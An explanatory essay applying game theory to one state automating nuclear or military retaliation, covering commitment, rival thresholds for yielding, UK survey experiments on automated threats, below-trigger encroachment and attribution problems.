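# One-sided automation of retaliation and how a rival state responds

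## The situation: one state automates, the other still chooses

An automated retaliation rule is a fixed instruction, carried out by a machine, to retaliate when stated conditions are met. Interest in such rules comes mainly from nuclear strategy, where a state wants its opponents to believe that it will respond to an attack even if the response would by then serve no purpose. *Out of the Loop* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2025) describes the nuclear version as a computer system that, once someone has turned it on, could launch weapons without further human intervention. The Soviet Union developed a partly automated system called Perimeter during the Cold War, and some American writers have since argued that the United States should have its own.

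Suppose that only one of two hostile states, A, binds itself to an automated retaliation rule. Its rival, B, keeps humans in charge of its decisions and learns what A is doing. B could yield, act in ways that stay just short of triggering the rule, strike before the rule takes effect, or automate as well. Game theory can help clarify which option serves B best and whether A still gains from having committed first once B has responded, but it cannot settle these questions alone.

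Every rule of this kind is set off by a trigger, such as a nuclear explosion on A's territory or troops crossing a line. The machine can be simple. Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green (2019), in *A Stable Nuclear Future?*, point out that militaries have for decades used systems that follow if-then instructions written by people, including in nuclear operations. Such systems often perform poorly in situations their designers did not foresee. The basic analysis leaves this problem aside and assumes that the rule fires if and only if B meets the trigger.

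### Why a leader's threat is different

A leader who threatens retaliation can still decide against it when the time comes, and the rival knows this. *The Art of Commitment*, a chapter of the economist Thomas Schelling's 1966 book *Arms and Influence*, starts by observing that nobody doubts a state's readiness to defend its homeland, while a promise to go to war over somebody else's territory needs a good deal of support before anyone believes it. Schelling worried that Moscow would expect Washington to reconsider its threats at the last moment and find a way to offer what his children called "one more chance".

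A state can announce that its response is automatic when it is not. In 1959 the Soviet premier, Nikita Khrushchev, told the American diplomat Averell Harriman that if the West sent tanks to hold Berlin, "our rockets will fly automatically". Schelling, who retells the story, suspects that Khrushchev may not have had any such rockets at the time. Even if he did, launching them would still have depended on his own later decision.

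Governments can do more than promise to retaliate. Leaders can make a threat in public, so that backing down would lose them support at home. They can put forces on hair-trigger alert or give launch authority to officers who are less likely to hesitate. They can also issue standing orders. A Norwegian directive of 1949 told officers to mobilise after an armed attack whether or not the government ordered it, and to treat any order to stop as false. A Swiss order of April 1940 told soldiers that any instruction not to fight was enemy propaganda. Schelling thinks both were mainly meant to maintain discipline and morale, but an invader who knew of them would have had reason to expect resistance.

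Britain's letters of last resort are a similar case. In them, each new prime minister tells the commanders of the country's missile submarines what to do if a nuclear strike has destroyed the government. Landis and Schwartzbach (2023), in *Which Games are Unaffected by Absolute Commitments?*, treat such a letter as a strategy that executes itself, but they have to assume that the commanders comply. A commander who opens the letter after the country has been destroyed might see no point in obeying it.

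All of these arrangements still require a person to act. Launching would arguably be irrational for that person, so the rival may still doubt that anyone will do it. Schwartz and Horowitz argue that automation has special force because it removes this last decision. The harm a war would cause then affects whether the weapons launch only if the designers program the machine to consider it.

Binding oneself in this way is a commitment, meaning a choice made in advance that its maker cannot later undo. Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, also use the word for choices that can be undone, but only at a significant loss. They call a commitment credible when others believe that its maker will follow through. They add that some commitments may be credible only to the extent that no human can intervene, which gives anyone making a threat a reason to delegate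 it to a machine.

States may also automate to ensure that they can still retaliate after a first strike has killed their leaders or cut their communications. Commitment addresses a different problem, in which A is able to retaliate but would rather not when the time comes.

### The deterrence game

A small game shows the problem. State A holds something that state B wants, such as a disputed island. B moves first and either leaves it alone or takes it. If B takes it, A either concedes or retaliates. The payoffs are invented and chosen for easy arithmetic.

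| What happens | A gets | B gets |
|---|---|---|
| B leaves the object alone | 1 | 0 |
| B takes it and A concedes | 0 | 1 |
| B takes it and A retaliates | −10 | −10 |

Each state wants the object, and each would much rather go without it than live through retaliation.

Without automation, the game can be solved by working backward from A's move. Once B has taken the object, A's best response, the choice that gives it most given what B has done, is to concede, because 0 is better than −10. B can work this out before it moves, so it expects 1 from taking the object and 0 from leaving it alone. B therefore takes the object, and A concedes.

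A could announce that it will retaliate. If B believed the announcement, its best response would be to leave the object alone, since 0 is better than −10, and A would never have to carry out its threat. This pair of plans is a Nash equilibrium, meaning that neither state could do better by changing its own plan while the other kept to its plan. But it is stable only as long as B never tests the threat. Game theorists therefore often use a stronger standard, subgame perfect equilibrium, which requires that every threat be in its maker's interest to carry out when the time comes. Retaliating would not be in A's interest once B had taken the object, so the only subgame perfect equilibrium of the game is the one in which B takes the object and A concedes.

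Landis and Schwartzbach give a version with the same payoffs for the two peaceful outcomes. One player has a coin and can hand it over or keep it. The other can then set off nuclear annihilation. Without commitment, the first player keeps the coin because annihilation is an empty threat. Landis and Schwartzbach make annihilation infinitely bad, but a loss of 10 is more useful because a finite loss lets B weigh some chance of retaliation against the value of the prize.

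The solution depends on A's own loss from retaliation and hardly at all on B's. If B's loss rose from 10 to 1,000, A would still prefer conceding, worth 0, to retaliating, worth −10, and B would still know it. A larger arsenal therefore does not help A if it only hurts B more. A could instead make conceding worse for itself, for example by staking its leader's reputation on a public promise to retaliate. If breaking the promise lowered A's payoff by *c*, conceding would be worth −*c*, and A would choose to retaliate once *c* was greater than 10. With these illustrative numbers, the embarrassment would have to be worse for A than the war. An automated retaliation rule leaves the payoffs unchanged and removes A's option to concede.

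Schelling's remark about homelands also implies a limit to the game. If A would rather fight than lose the object, its threat is already credible and it doesn't need to bind itself. Automation makes the threat more credible only if A would back down given the choice.

### The driver without a steering wheel

The usual illustration of commitment is the game of chicken. Two drivers head straight for each other, and the first to swerve loses. One of them pulls off the steering wheel and throws it out of the window. That driver can no longer swerve, and the other can see this, so only the other driver can now prevent a crash. Schwartz and Horowitz credit the image to Schelling's 1966 book, while Horowitz and colleagues cite Herman Kahn's *On Escalation*, published a year earlier.

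This reasoning appears throughout Schelling's work. In *Bargaining as Binding Oneself*, he recalls that in graduate school he hit on the idea that "the power to constrain an adversary may depend on the power to bind oneself". His older example is an army that burns the bridge behind it, so that an enemy who was counting on a retreat has to reconsider. He also borrows the "last clear chance" doctrine from accident law, which assigns responsibility for a collision to the party who could still have prevented it when the other no longer could. In strategy, he argues, when both sides dread the collision, the advantage often goes to whoever arranges matters to their liking and leaves the last clear chance to the opponent.

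In economics, the leader is the player who commits first, and the follower is the player who sees that commitment and then chooses. The terms belong to Heinrich von Stackelberg's 1934 model of competition between firms. In a Stackelberg game, the leader works out the follower's best response to each possible commitment, then picks the commitment that gives the leader the best outcome. In the deterrence game, A leads by putting the rule in place. B, the follower, must then choose between 0 and −10, which is why the rule can make it yield. A's first-mover advantage is what it gains by committing first instead of second or not at all. In the illustration, this is at most 1 point, the difference between keeping the object and losing it, and A must risk 10 points for that advantage.

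The rule can influence B only if B knows about it, just as removing the steering wheel in a game of chicken can influence the other driver only if that driver knows it is gone.

### The order of events

State A cannot automate retaliation as quickly as a driver can throw away a steering wheel. It has to build the system first, and B may hear of the project long before the system works. Schwartz and Horowitz note that automated launch does not completely remove human choice, because people would still have to design the system, activate it and, depending on the programming, refrain from overriding it. These steps happen at different times, and B's useful options depend on how far A has got.

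| Stage | What A can still do | Responses open to B |
|---|---|---|
| Decision to build | Cancel the project | None until B learns of it |
| Window before activation | Cancel or delay; concede if B takes the object | Early strike; race to automate |
| Activation | No longer concede | B now faces a fixed rule |
| Crisis | Nothing: the machine applies the rule | Yield; act below the trigger |

The window before activation is the time between B learning of the project and the rule taking effect. The window may be long if B learns early, and there is none if A keeps the project secret until activation. A state may also finish its system and leave it switched off. Former Soviet officers have said that Perimeter was to be activated in a crisis, and under such a plan the window can last into the crisis.

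Activation means that A can no longer choose to concede. If A's leader kept a working override, then after B took the object the leader would again compare 0 with −10 and use the override. B could predict this, so the automated threat would be no more credible than the leader's own. Real systems may fall in between, with an override that is slow or unreliable, and B would then have to guess the chance that it works in time.

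An early strike, whether on A or on the system under construction, belongs to the window before A's rule is active, because an attack on A after activation could itself trigger retaliation. The race to automate belongs there too, because B's own rule can make A back down only while A can still choose to. Once A's rule is active, A has no decision left for B to influence, and a second rule on B's side cannot restore it.

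B can yield or act below the trigger only after activation. Yielding means leaving the object alone because the rule is in force, and before activation B has no reason to do so, since A would still concede. Acting below the trigger means taking what B can without meeting the rule's condition, so that condition must already be in force. During the window, B can still study the rule and prepare, if it can find out what the trigger is.

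The names "leader" and "follower" fit this sequence only loosely. In Stackelberg's model, the leader is bound before the follower moves. Here, B can move during the window, after A has shown its intention but before A is bound.

The sequence also assumes that B can take the object only when the crisis comes. If B could take it during the window, the game without automation would still apply, so B would take it and A would concede. A's project would then have sped up the loss that A hoped to prevent.

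## Why a fixed rule can make the rival yield

Once A's rule is active, B gets −10 if it takes the object and 0 if it doesn't, so B yields and A keeps the object. This outcome is also a subgame perfect equilibrium, because A has no later decision at which it would prefer to concede.

The calculation assumes that B knows the rule exists and is certain that it will work. A real rival would have to guess.

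### How sure the rival has to be

Let *p* be the chance, in B's judgement, that taking the object will lead to retaliation. Let *V* be what B gains by taking the object if no retaliation follows, and *L* what B loses if it does. Leaving the object alone gives B 0. Taking it gives B, on average,

(1 − *p*) × *V* − *p* × *L*.

B does better to yield when this is less than 0, which happens when

*p* > *V* / (*V* + *L*).

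In the illustration, *V* is 1 and *L* is 10, so the threshold is 1/11, or about 9 percent. If the object were worth 5 to B, the threshold would be 5/15, or 1/3. A rival will give up a small prize on fairly weak evidence that the rule is real, but it needs much better evidence to give up a large one.

In *The Theory and Practice of Blackmail* (RAND Corporation, 1968), Ellsberg observed that a threatener has to make the threat "sufficiently plausible" to the victim. The threshold expresses as a number how plausible the threat must be. Ellsberg's list of techniques for making a threat plausible puts binding oneself irrevocably first, ahead of putting up forfeits, making the victim unsure of what would be rational, and seeming irrational.

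It also changes the value of a large arsenal. Raising B's loss made no difference while *p* was 0, but once *p* is above 0, a larger loss lowers the threshold at which B yields. At a loss of 1,000 the threshold falls to 1/1,001, so B would yield to even a small chance that the machine was switched on.

B may be unsure whether the rule is active and whether A's leader would retaliate without it. If B puts these chances at *q* and *r*, the chance of retaliation *p* equals *q* + (1 − *q*) × *r*. When *r* is 5 percent, B yields over an object worth 1 once *q* exceeds about 4 percent, and over an object worth 5 once *q* reaches about 30 percent. If B already thought the leader likely enough to retaliate, it would have yielded without the machine, so automation changes B's choice only when it raises *p* from below the threshold to above it.

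A low threshold gives A a reason to bluff. If a 10 percent suspicion is enough to make B yield, A might claim to have automated without building anything. Schwartz and Horowitz (2026), in *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot*, think this incentive makes true claims harder to believe as well. B might also doubt the claim because leaders dislike giving up control over such decisions, and A is unlikely to show B the source code, since B might find a weakness in it. B might take the claim more seriously if A were losing a war, or if A's government were an autocracy known to distrust its own officers. Intelligence could also help B assess whether A is telling the truth. A public announcement would make the claim somewhat more credible, because a leader caught lying would have more trouble being believed later.

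The threshold also means A does not need a machine that always retaliates. With *V* at 1 and *L* at 10, a machine that retaliated one time in ten would be enough, since taking the object would then give B 0.9 − 1, or −0.1, on average. This resembles Schelling's "threat that leaves something to chance". Schwartz and Horowitz retell his example of two mountain climbers tied together. One climber cannot credibly threaten to jump, but can move closer to the edge, and the other may give in before they both slip. The weakness of this design is that A has to know B's stakes. If the object were really worth 5 to B, a one-in-ten machine would not stop B from taking it.

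### What a committed state can force

The deterrence game is small enough to solve by inspection. For larger games, Hall-Andersen and Schwartzbach (2021) give a general method in *Game theory on the blockchain*. They treat a commitment as a cut, in which a player removes some of its own later moves before play begins. The player must leave at least one move at each decision so that the game can continue.

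State A has one decision with two moves, retaliating and conceding, so it can make three cuts. It can remove nothing, remove retaliation or remove conceding. After either of the first two, B takes the object and A gets 0. If A removes conceding, as an automated retaliation rule does, B leaves the object alone and A gets 1. Hall-Andersen and Schwartzbach prove that letting one player make a cut gives the same result as a Stackelberg game with that player as leader. They add that the option to commit first is never a disadvantage, since a player can always choose a commitment that removes nothing. This claim applies only to having the option, in a model where a commitment takes effect as soon as the player chooses it.

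Checking every possible cut soon becomes impractical, because their number grows exponentially with the size of the game. Hall-Andersen and Schwartzbach found a shortcut for games with two commitments in which the players can see all earlier moves. Landis and Schwartzbach restate it for two players, the first of whom commits before the second. The algorithm starts from the endings and works back to the opening move. At each point it lists the outcomes that the first player can force, by these rules:

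- At an ending, the list contains only that ending.
- Where the second player chooses between two branches, an outcome on one branch's list stays only if the other branch's list has something worse for the second player.
- Where the first player chooses, the lists of both branches are combined. Any other ending below that point joins them if the second player prefers it to something already listed.

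At the opening move, the first player picks whichever outcome on the list it likes best.

In Landis and Schwartzbach's coin game, the first player moves last, deciding whether to set off annihilation after the second player, the holder, has kept the coin. The first player can do either, so the list there contains both annihilation and the holder keeping the coin in peace. One step earlier, the holder chooses between keeping the coin and handing it over, which is worth 0 to the holder.

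The first player can make the holder hand over the coin by committing to annihilation if the holder refuses, since the holder likes annihilation less than losing the coin. It can also bring about the ending in which the holder keeps the coin in peace, because the holder prefers that to handing it over. It cannot force annihilation, because the holder can always avoid it by giving up the coin, and there is no worse outcome to threaten. Of the two peaceful endings, the first player chooses the one in which it gets the coin. Giving annihilation a payoff of −10 instead of an infinite loss leads to the same answer for the deterrence game.

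The first player could not have obtained the coin without the possibility of annihilation, even though annihilation is not on the final list. The first player had to be able to bring it about, and the second had to be willing to give way to avoid it. The algorithm does not account for how much the first player would suffer, because each test compares outcomes only by their value to the second player. This is reasonable as long as the second player always gives way to a sufficient threat.

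### Commitments that respond to other commitments

An ordinary automated retaliation rule responds to what B does. Landis and Schwartzbach focus mainly on a stronger kind, called absolute commitments, which can also depend on what the other side has committed itself to.

The British letters of last resort illustrate the idea. Suppose a new prime minister learns that an enemy has ordered its submarines to strike if the letter calls for retaliation, and that enemy spies will certainly read the letter. Ordering retaliation would provoke an attack, while forbidding it would leave Britain defenceless. If Britain had committed first, the prime minister could have declared that Britain would attack unless its enemies ordered their submarines not to retaliate, and the enemies would have complied without anyone firing.

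In the deterrence game, whichever state makes this kind of commitment first gets the object. If A commits first, B cannot undo A's rule by committing later, because B's only decision is the opening move, and binding itself to a move is the same as making it. If B commits first, it can bind itself to take the object whatever rule A adopts. A would then get −10 if it automated retaliation and 0 if it did not, so it would do better not to automate.

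A third state, perhaps an ally of B, might be able to block the threat against B. Landis and Schwartzbach analyze a three-player game in which one player threatens another and the third wants to stop it. The third player can cancel the threat with a counter-threat, but only by committing before the other two. If it commits last, it already knows whether it will have to carry out the counter-threat, and it won't choose an action that leaves it worse off. They prove more generally that once a player has a profitable threat, a further commitment made last cannot remove it.

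All of this depends on whether each side can read the other's commitments. Landis and Schwartzbach are writing about smart contracts, which are blockchain programs that run automatically. Anyone can inspect these programs, and even their creators cannot change them. Nuclear launch rules are secret, so a state would be responding to its own intelligence about its rival's rule.

Commitments that respond to other players can also benefit everyone. *Smart contracts and reaction-function games* (2025) models them as plans that map the others' actions to one's own, an idea it traces to von Neumann. It shows that such plans can support efficient outcomes that are not Nash equilibria of the ordinary game, for example when several parties each agree to invest if the others do. A and B have no similar bargain, because only one of them can have the object and each peaceful ending gives one state 1 and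 the other 0.

### Rivals that no threat deters

In the cases so far, B would rather give up the object than fight. An undeterrable rival prefers to challenge even when retaliation is certain. It may think the object is worth a war, or its leaders may believe that war is coming anyway.

A may not know which kind of rival it faces. Let *u* be the share of possible rivals that are undeterrable. If A automates, the others yield and A gets 1, while the undeterrable ones bring on a war and A gets −10. On average A gets

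(1 − *u*) × 1 − *u* × 10 = 1 − 11*u*.

Without the rule, either kind of rival takes the object, and A concedes and gets a payoff of 0. Automating is therefore better than conceding only when *u* is below 1/11. In this illustration, A gains 0.45 on average if 5 percent of rivals are undeterrable and loses 1.2 on average if 20 percent are.

The limit of 1/11 matches B's threshold because both states would be risking 10 to gain 1. A more destructive war would make a deterrable rival easier to deter, but it would also make a mistake about the rival far worse for A. If each side would lose 1,000 in a war, B would yield to a much smaller chance of retaliation, but A could tolerate at most a 1 in 1,001 chance that B cannot be deterred.

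Sawada, Boleslavsky and colleagues study this problem in a fuller model in *Designing Signals for Deterrence* (2026). A defender holds an object, and only the defender knows whether it values the object enough to fight for it. Only the challenger knows how much it wants the object. War is destructive, and either side may win. In one of their numerical examples, the challenger has a 40 percent chance of winning a war, and fighting would reduce its payoff by 0.4. Any challenger that values the object at more than 1 will attack even a defender that is certain to fight.

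The defender can "burn bridges" by staking its reputation on a threat. If the stake is high enough, even a defender that would otherwise concede prefers to fight. The challenger then faces much the same situation as B does under an automated retaliation rule.

Sawada and colleagues prove that such a weak defender wants to lock itself in only if the value of the object, multiplied by the chance that the challenger can be deterred, outweighs the loss from war, multiplied by the chance that it cannot. With an object worth 1 and a loss of 10 from war, their condition again gives a limit of 1/11. In their own example, the object is worth 0.8 to the weak defender and war would leave it with −1.02, so it can accept up to about 44 percent undeterrable challengers. In one of their cases, 60 percent are undeterrable, and the weak defender does not want to commit. In another, a third are undeterrable,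 and it wants to commit but cannot stake enough reputation to do so.

A defender that can make its penalty for backing down large enough does better, on average, than one that relies on costly signals. However, war becomes more likely when weak defenders bind themselves to fight, because undeterrable challengers now meet resistance instead of a concession. The deterrence game is the simplest example. Without the rule A always concedes, so adopting it raises the chance of war from zero to *u*.

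### Committing only to a signal

Sawada and colleagues propose that a state could commit in advance only to how it signals, and stay free to fight or back down. Before it knows its resolve, meaning how much it will care about a future dispute, the state adopts a public rule that assigns a visible and costly action, such as mobilising troops, to each level of resolve. When a dispute arises, the state learns its resolve and takes the prescribed action. The challenger sees the action and decides whether to attack. If it attacks, the state can still concede.

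The rule reduces how much a resolute state must give up to signal its resolve. Normally, it must give up enough that an irresolute state would not copy it, which is at least 0.32 in the example with 60 percent undeterrable challengers. Under the signalling rule, the irresolute state cannot choose its action and therefore cannot copy, so the smallest visible signal, which requires giving up 0.1, is enough to tell the two apart.

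The rule can even make mobilising a sign of weakness and doing nothing a sign of strength. This can happen if the state is more likely than not to be resolute, because it saves money by mobilising only in the less likely case, when it is irresolute.

The proofs show that if a state cannot stake enough reputation on a threat to rule out bluffing, the signalling rule gives it a higher average payoff and makes war less likely. A state that can stake enough does better by burning bridges. Sawada and colleagues suggest laws as one way to commit and point to existing schemes such as DEFCON, the American system of military alert levels. Automated systems are another means of commitment. A machine could assess the state's resolve and issue warnings, or even use up ammunition without hurting anyone, while people kept the decision to retaliate.

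In the deterrence game as it stands, an honest signal would not help A, because it would only confirm what B already knows, that A would concede. Signals are useful when B thinks that A might fight. The design also requires that the state cannot tamper with the rule after learning that its resolve is low, which is when it would most want to. Sawada and colleagues leave imperfect commitment, where the state could tamper with the rule, to later research.

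### Three survey experiments

The models assume that an automated threat raises B's estimate of the chance of retaliation, and that a higher estimate makes B more willing to yield. In *Delegating Destruction*, Schwartz and Horowitz (2026) tested both steps in three preregistered experiments in the United Kingdom.

In the scenario, set in 2030, Russia has invaded Estonia, a NATO member, and Vladimir Putin threatens to launch at least one nuclear weapon at targets in Britain and elsewhere in Europe if NATO uses missiles or strike aircraft against his forces there. In one version Putin decides whether to launch, while in the other, artificial intelligence systems launch automatically if Russia's early-warning systems detect NATO missiles or the deployment of strike aircraft. British and American intelligence agencies confirm the order in both versions, and in the second they also confirm that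 the automated launch system is on.

Russia corresponds to A and Britain to B. The scenario fits the deterrence game only loosely, because Russia has just seized the territory it wants to keep. Schwartz and Horowitz accept that readers could see the threat either as deterrence or as an attempt to make NATO abandon a promise. Respondents also learn of the system only once it is running, so the experiments cannot show what a rival would do before activation.

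| | Study 1 | Study 2 | Study 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Respondents | 800 UK citizens | About 1,060 UK citizens | 117 Members of Parliament (MPs) |
| Date | September 2023 | February 2024 | October 2024 |
| Comparison of the two threats | Between groups | Between groups | Each MP read both, in random order |
| Effect of automation on the perceived chance of nuclear use if NATO crosses the line | 12.3 points higher | Significantly higher | No significant change |
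| Effect on support for crossing the line | Significantly lower | Lower, but not significantly | About 9 points lower |
| Effect on the perceived chance of accidental use | Over 13 points higher | Significantly higher | No significant change |

Study 1 fits the theory best. Respondents who read about the automated threat thought nuclear use was more likely, and 20 percent of them strongly opposed crossing the line, compared with 10.9 percent of those who read that Putin would decide. In the working paper, Schwartz and Horowitz estimate that the change in perceived credibility accounts for over a quarter of the effect on willingness to back down. Even so, between 42 and 47 percent of respondents supported crossing the line.

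The automated version in Study 1 stated that a computer, not Putin, would make the final decision. Schwartz and Horowitz removed this sentence in Study 2 because a real system might well include an override, and they used the same milder wording with the MPs. Members of the public still found the automated threat more credible, but the effect on backing down was no longer statistically significant, though it was in the expected direction. The milder wording may have left some respondents thinking that Putin could still stop the launch, but the experiment did not test this.

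Respondents also read a vaguer warning that did not mention nuclear weapons, which separates the effect of automation from that of making the threat explicit. After the vague warning, MPs put the chance of nuclear use at 34.3 percent on average. The average was 38.5 percent when Putin made an explicit threat and kept the decision, and 39.1 percent when he automated it. On a seven-point scale, the explicit threat raised MPs' opposition to crossing the line by 0.39 points, and automation added another 0.18, about half as much.

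Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that fear of accidents might also help the threatening state, since a frightened target may back down. The threshold formula gives reason to doubt this, because an accidental launch can happen even if B yields. If the chance of an accident is *a*, yielding gives B −*a* × *L* instead of 0, and the threshold rises to (*V* + *a* × *L*) / (*V* + *L*). With *V* at 1, *L* at 10 and a 5 percent chance of an accident, the threshold rises from 9 percent to about 14 percent. Fear of accidents would make B more willing to yield only if yielding made an accident less likely, for instance because A would then switch the system off.

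### Why the MPs backed down

The MPs' answers do not fit the formula, under which an MP who sees the same chance of retaliation and the same stakes should make the same choice whether or not the threat is automated. Their support for crossing the line fell by about nine points, or roughly ten of the 117 MPs, when the threat was automated (p ≈ 0.02), yet their average estimate of the chance of nuclear use stayed near 39 percent.

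At 39 percent, crossing the line makes sense only for someone who values the benefit at no less than about 64 percent of the loss from a nuclear strike. With stakes of 1 and 10, nobody would cross it under either threat. Many MPs must therefore have had much higher thresholds than those in the illustration, which is plausible because Russia threatened to use at least one weapon rather than to destroy Britain, and because abandoning Estonia would have broken a treaty. The averages could also hide some movement. If MPs close to their thresholds raised their estimates while others lowered theirs, support would fall even though the mean stayed the same.

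One of Schwartz and Horowitz's two explanations is that MPs were less sure of their estimates for the automated threat, because the technology is new and nobody can bargain with a computer. They compare this to Pascal's Wager, the argument that it is safer to believe in God, even if God is unlikely to exist, because the possible loss from not believing is infinite. The comparison is imperfect, because if the loss were infinite, the threshold for backing down would be 0, and an MP who saw a 39 percent chance of nuclear use would back down whether a machine or Putin made the decision.

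Uncertainty about the chance does not matter by itself in the formula. An MP who thinks the chance could equally well be 9 or 69 percent has the same average payoff as one who is confident that it is 39. To explain the result, MPs would have to dislike not knowing the odds. In *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms*, Ellsberg (1961) found that in highly ambiguous situations many people act as if the worst outcomes were somewhat likelier than their own best estimates. Take an MP with *V* at 8 and *L* at 10, whose threshold is about 44 percent. At an estimate of 39 percent, this MP would cross the line. If the machine's unfamiliarity led the MP to act as though the chance were 45 percent, the MP would back down even though the estimate was still 39.

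The other explanation is political. MPs may have felt that backing down would be easier to justify to voters if they could point to an unprecedented automated system. If B suffers an embarrassment of *e* by yielding, the threshold for yielding becomes (*V* + *e*) / (*V* + *L*). With *V* at 5, *L* at 10 and *e* at 1, the threshold is 40 percent, so an MP who puts the chance of retaliation at 39 percent just prefers to cross. Without the embarrassment, the threshold is 33 percent and the same MP yields. A machine could therefore help A by giving B's leaders an excuse to yield, even if they thought it no more likely than Putin to launch.

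Schwartz and Horowitz did not test either explanation, and their sample of 117 is small. In their later article, they call the 9- to 13-point changes they found "meaningful but modest" and stress that many respondents did not change their views.

Schwartz and Horowitz had also expected automation to have a drawback for the threatening state, by alarming the target and turning its people towards rearmament. But in Study 1, the automated threat did not make respondents feel significantly more threatened by Russia, more willing to raise military spending or more opposed to nuclear disarmament than the explicit threat that left Putin in control. They think there was little room for change, because any explicit nuclear threat already alarmed people and left few in favour of disarmament. They did not ask the MPs these questions.

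Both explicit threats made the public feel more threatened than the vague warning did, increased support for military spending, and reduced support for disarmament. Automating nuclear threats might therefore provoke little further rearmament if a state already makes them openly, but a good deal if it had only hinted at nuclear use.

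## How the rival can act below the trigger or around the rule

B has options besides yielding once the rule is active. In the deterrence game, B could only take the whole object or leave it alone, but most disputed territory can be taken in parts. B could land on one beach of the island or let its fishing fleet use the surrounding waters, and the rule would respond only if its designers had included that act in the trigger.

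### Taking less than the trigger

Suppose B can take any share *x* of the object, leaving A with 1 − *x*. The rule triggers retaliation once *x* reaches *k*, and retaliation still leaves both states with −10. Below *k*, B gains by taking more, so its best response is to take just under *k*, which leaves A with about 1 − *k*.

If *k* is 0.3, for example, B gets almost 0.3 and A keeps just over 0.7. A still does much better than without the rule, when B would take everything, but its first-mover advantage has shrunk from 1 point to 0.7. A's leaders would not choose to fight over the share B takes, because fighting would cut A's payoff from 0.7 to −10.

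Leaving B a share it can take without triggering the rule does make the rest easier to protect. If B thinks the rule works with probability *p*, taking the whole object gives it 1 − 11*p* on average, while stopping just under the trigger gives it about *k* for certain. B stops when *p* is above (1 − *k*)/11. With *k* at 0.3, the threshold is about 6.4 percent, compared with 9 percent when B's only alternative was to get nothing.

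In the model, every share is equally valuable. If the first 30 percent of an island includes its only harbour, a trigger based on square kilometres protects less than it seems to.

### Small steps

B may not stop at one share. In *Arms and Influence*, Schelling explains the tactic of gradual encroachment with a child whose parents have said not to go in the water. The child sits on the bank with both feet in, then stands up, then wades about, and can argue each time that hardly anything has changed. Before long the parents are calling out not to swim too far. Schelling argues that where no sharp break separates a minor trespass from a serious one, an intruder can begin with something too small to provoke a response and gradually enlarge it. The intruder can also pass off the first move as a mistake, withdrawing if it meets resistance and otherwise gaining a precedent.

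The online magazine War on the Rocks describes a similar pattern in Korea, where repeated probes against the US-South Korea alliance seem designed to stay below its threshold for retaliation.

Against a machine, the result depends on whether the rule adds the steps together. The table uses the same illustrative numbers.

| Rule | What B takes | What A keeps |
|---|---|---|
| No rule | Everything at once | 0 |
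| Fires if B takes anything | Nothing | 1 |
| Fires at 0.3, adding all steps together | Just under 0.3 | Just over 0.7 |
| Fires at 0.3, judging each step separately | Everything, in four steps | 0 |
| Fires at 0.3, with the total starting again each year | Everything, by the fourth year | 0 |

When the rule applies to each step separately, B can take just under 0.3 three times, which leaves A with a little over 0.1, and then take the rest. The rule only delays A's loss. Lowering the trigger to 0.05 would delay it longer, since B would need 21 steps instead of four, but A would still lose everything.

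A rule that keeps a running total stops B for good just short of 0.3. A machine may do this better than a leader. The parents in Schelling's story lose ground because they consider whether each new step is really different, a judgement that a running total does not require. The rule's designers still have to decide in advance which acts belong to the same total and how long to keep counting. The total also leaves out any step too small for A's sensors to detect.

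### What states have done near red lines

Red lines, which are limits that a state says others must not cross, work like triggers that leaders apply. The political scientist Dan Altman (2015), in *Red lines and faits accomplis in interstate coercion and crisis*, describes a crisis as a contest between a challenger that tries to make gains by fait accompli and an opponent that sets red lines to prevent this. A fait accompli is a limited gain that a state simply takes, hoping that the other side will accept the loss rather than escalate.

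One of his two case studies is the Berlin blockade of 1948–49. The Soviet Union closed the land routes to West Berlin without attacking anyone, and the Western powers flew supplies over the blockade, which left Moscow to decide whether to shoot. Each side looked for a way to advance without firing first.

Altman also collected data on every "land grab" since 1918. Two-thirds of them targeted one of the two kinds of geographical grey area he coded: islands lying awkwardly between the core territories of two states, and places where the border was ambiguous. He concludes that grey areas make it easier to gain territory without provoking a war, and so make seizures more likely. He also finds that states have gained territory far more often by fait accompli than by threatening an opponent into giving it up.

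The size of the dataset depends on what counts as a case. The National Interest's *Wanna Conquer Some Territory?* (2018) cites a 2017 article by Altman for its count of 112 land grabs between 1918 and 2016. His later book, *Taking Territory*, instead counts conquest attempts and finds 175 between 1918 and 2024. According to the Dickey Center's *Dan Altman* (2026), the book shows that states before 1945 often started a war and then tried to occupy large territories, while states today more often seize a small region and try to avoid war.

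The threshold model predicts this behaviour, but the data can't show how much red lines contributed to it. The data leave out seizures that a clear red line prevented. The two-thirds figure would also be weaker evidence if most disputed territory were already a grey area. People enforced these red lines, so a challenger could hope they would let a doubtful case pass. A machine would decide such a case however its program implied, and B might not know which way that was.

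A review in South Asian Voices argues that Altman's account of "advancing without attacking" fails for India and Pakistan, because neither avoids using force when it sees an opportunity. His account applies best to a rival that wants both to gain something and to avoid a war, as B does in the deterrence game.

### Hiding behind other suspects

A trigger may have to specify who acted as well as what happened. B can then get around the rule if A can't tell who is responsible. For example, the soldiers who entered Ukraine in March 2014 wore no insignia, and Russia at first denied involvement.

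Baliga, Bueno de Mesquita and Wolitzky model this problem in *Deterrence with Imperfect Attribution* (2020), with cyberattacks in mind. A defender faces several possible attackers, and at most one of them gets an opportunity to attack. The defender then receives a signal, which represents all its evidence about whether an attack took place and who carried it out. The signal can lead the defender to miss a real attack, believe in one that never happened, or blame the wrong attacker. In 1998, for example, American investigators first blamed Iraq for break-ins to military computer networks that three teenagers had carried out.

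An attacker in the model weighs its gain against how much attacking raises its chance of suffering retaliation. Suffering retaliation counts as a loss of 1, so if attacking raised that chance from 10 to 40 percent, the attacker would go ahead only if it stood to gain more than 0.3. The defender loses 1 if it hits an innocent party, so it retaliates when the benefit it expects is greater than the chance that its suspect is innocent.

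If a third state becomes more aggressive, the defender will suspect that state more after any apparent attack and suspect B less. B then faces less risk of retaliation, so it attacks more often too. An attacker may also imitate another, and the model predicts that it will pick one that is already aggressive and easy to identify. American authorities say that Russian military intelligence tried to make its cyberattack on the 2018 Winter Olympics look like North Korea's work.

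A fixed rule would remove part of this cover. In the model, the third state's aggression helps B only by changing the defender's suspicions. If a machine always gave the same response to the same evidence, those suspicions would not affect its response, so B would gain nothing just because another state had become more hostile. B would still gain from evidence that pointed away from it.

Baliga and colleagues also consider a defender that can commit in advance to a retaliation policy, for instance through a doctrine or by giving commanders authority to respond. They prove that, compared with the case without commitment, no attacker attacks more often, and each attacker faces at least as much retaliation after at least one kind of signal. However, the best policy can involve less retaliation after weak evidence.

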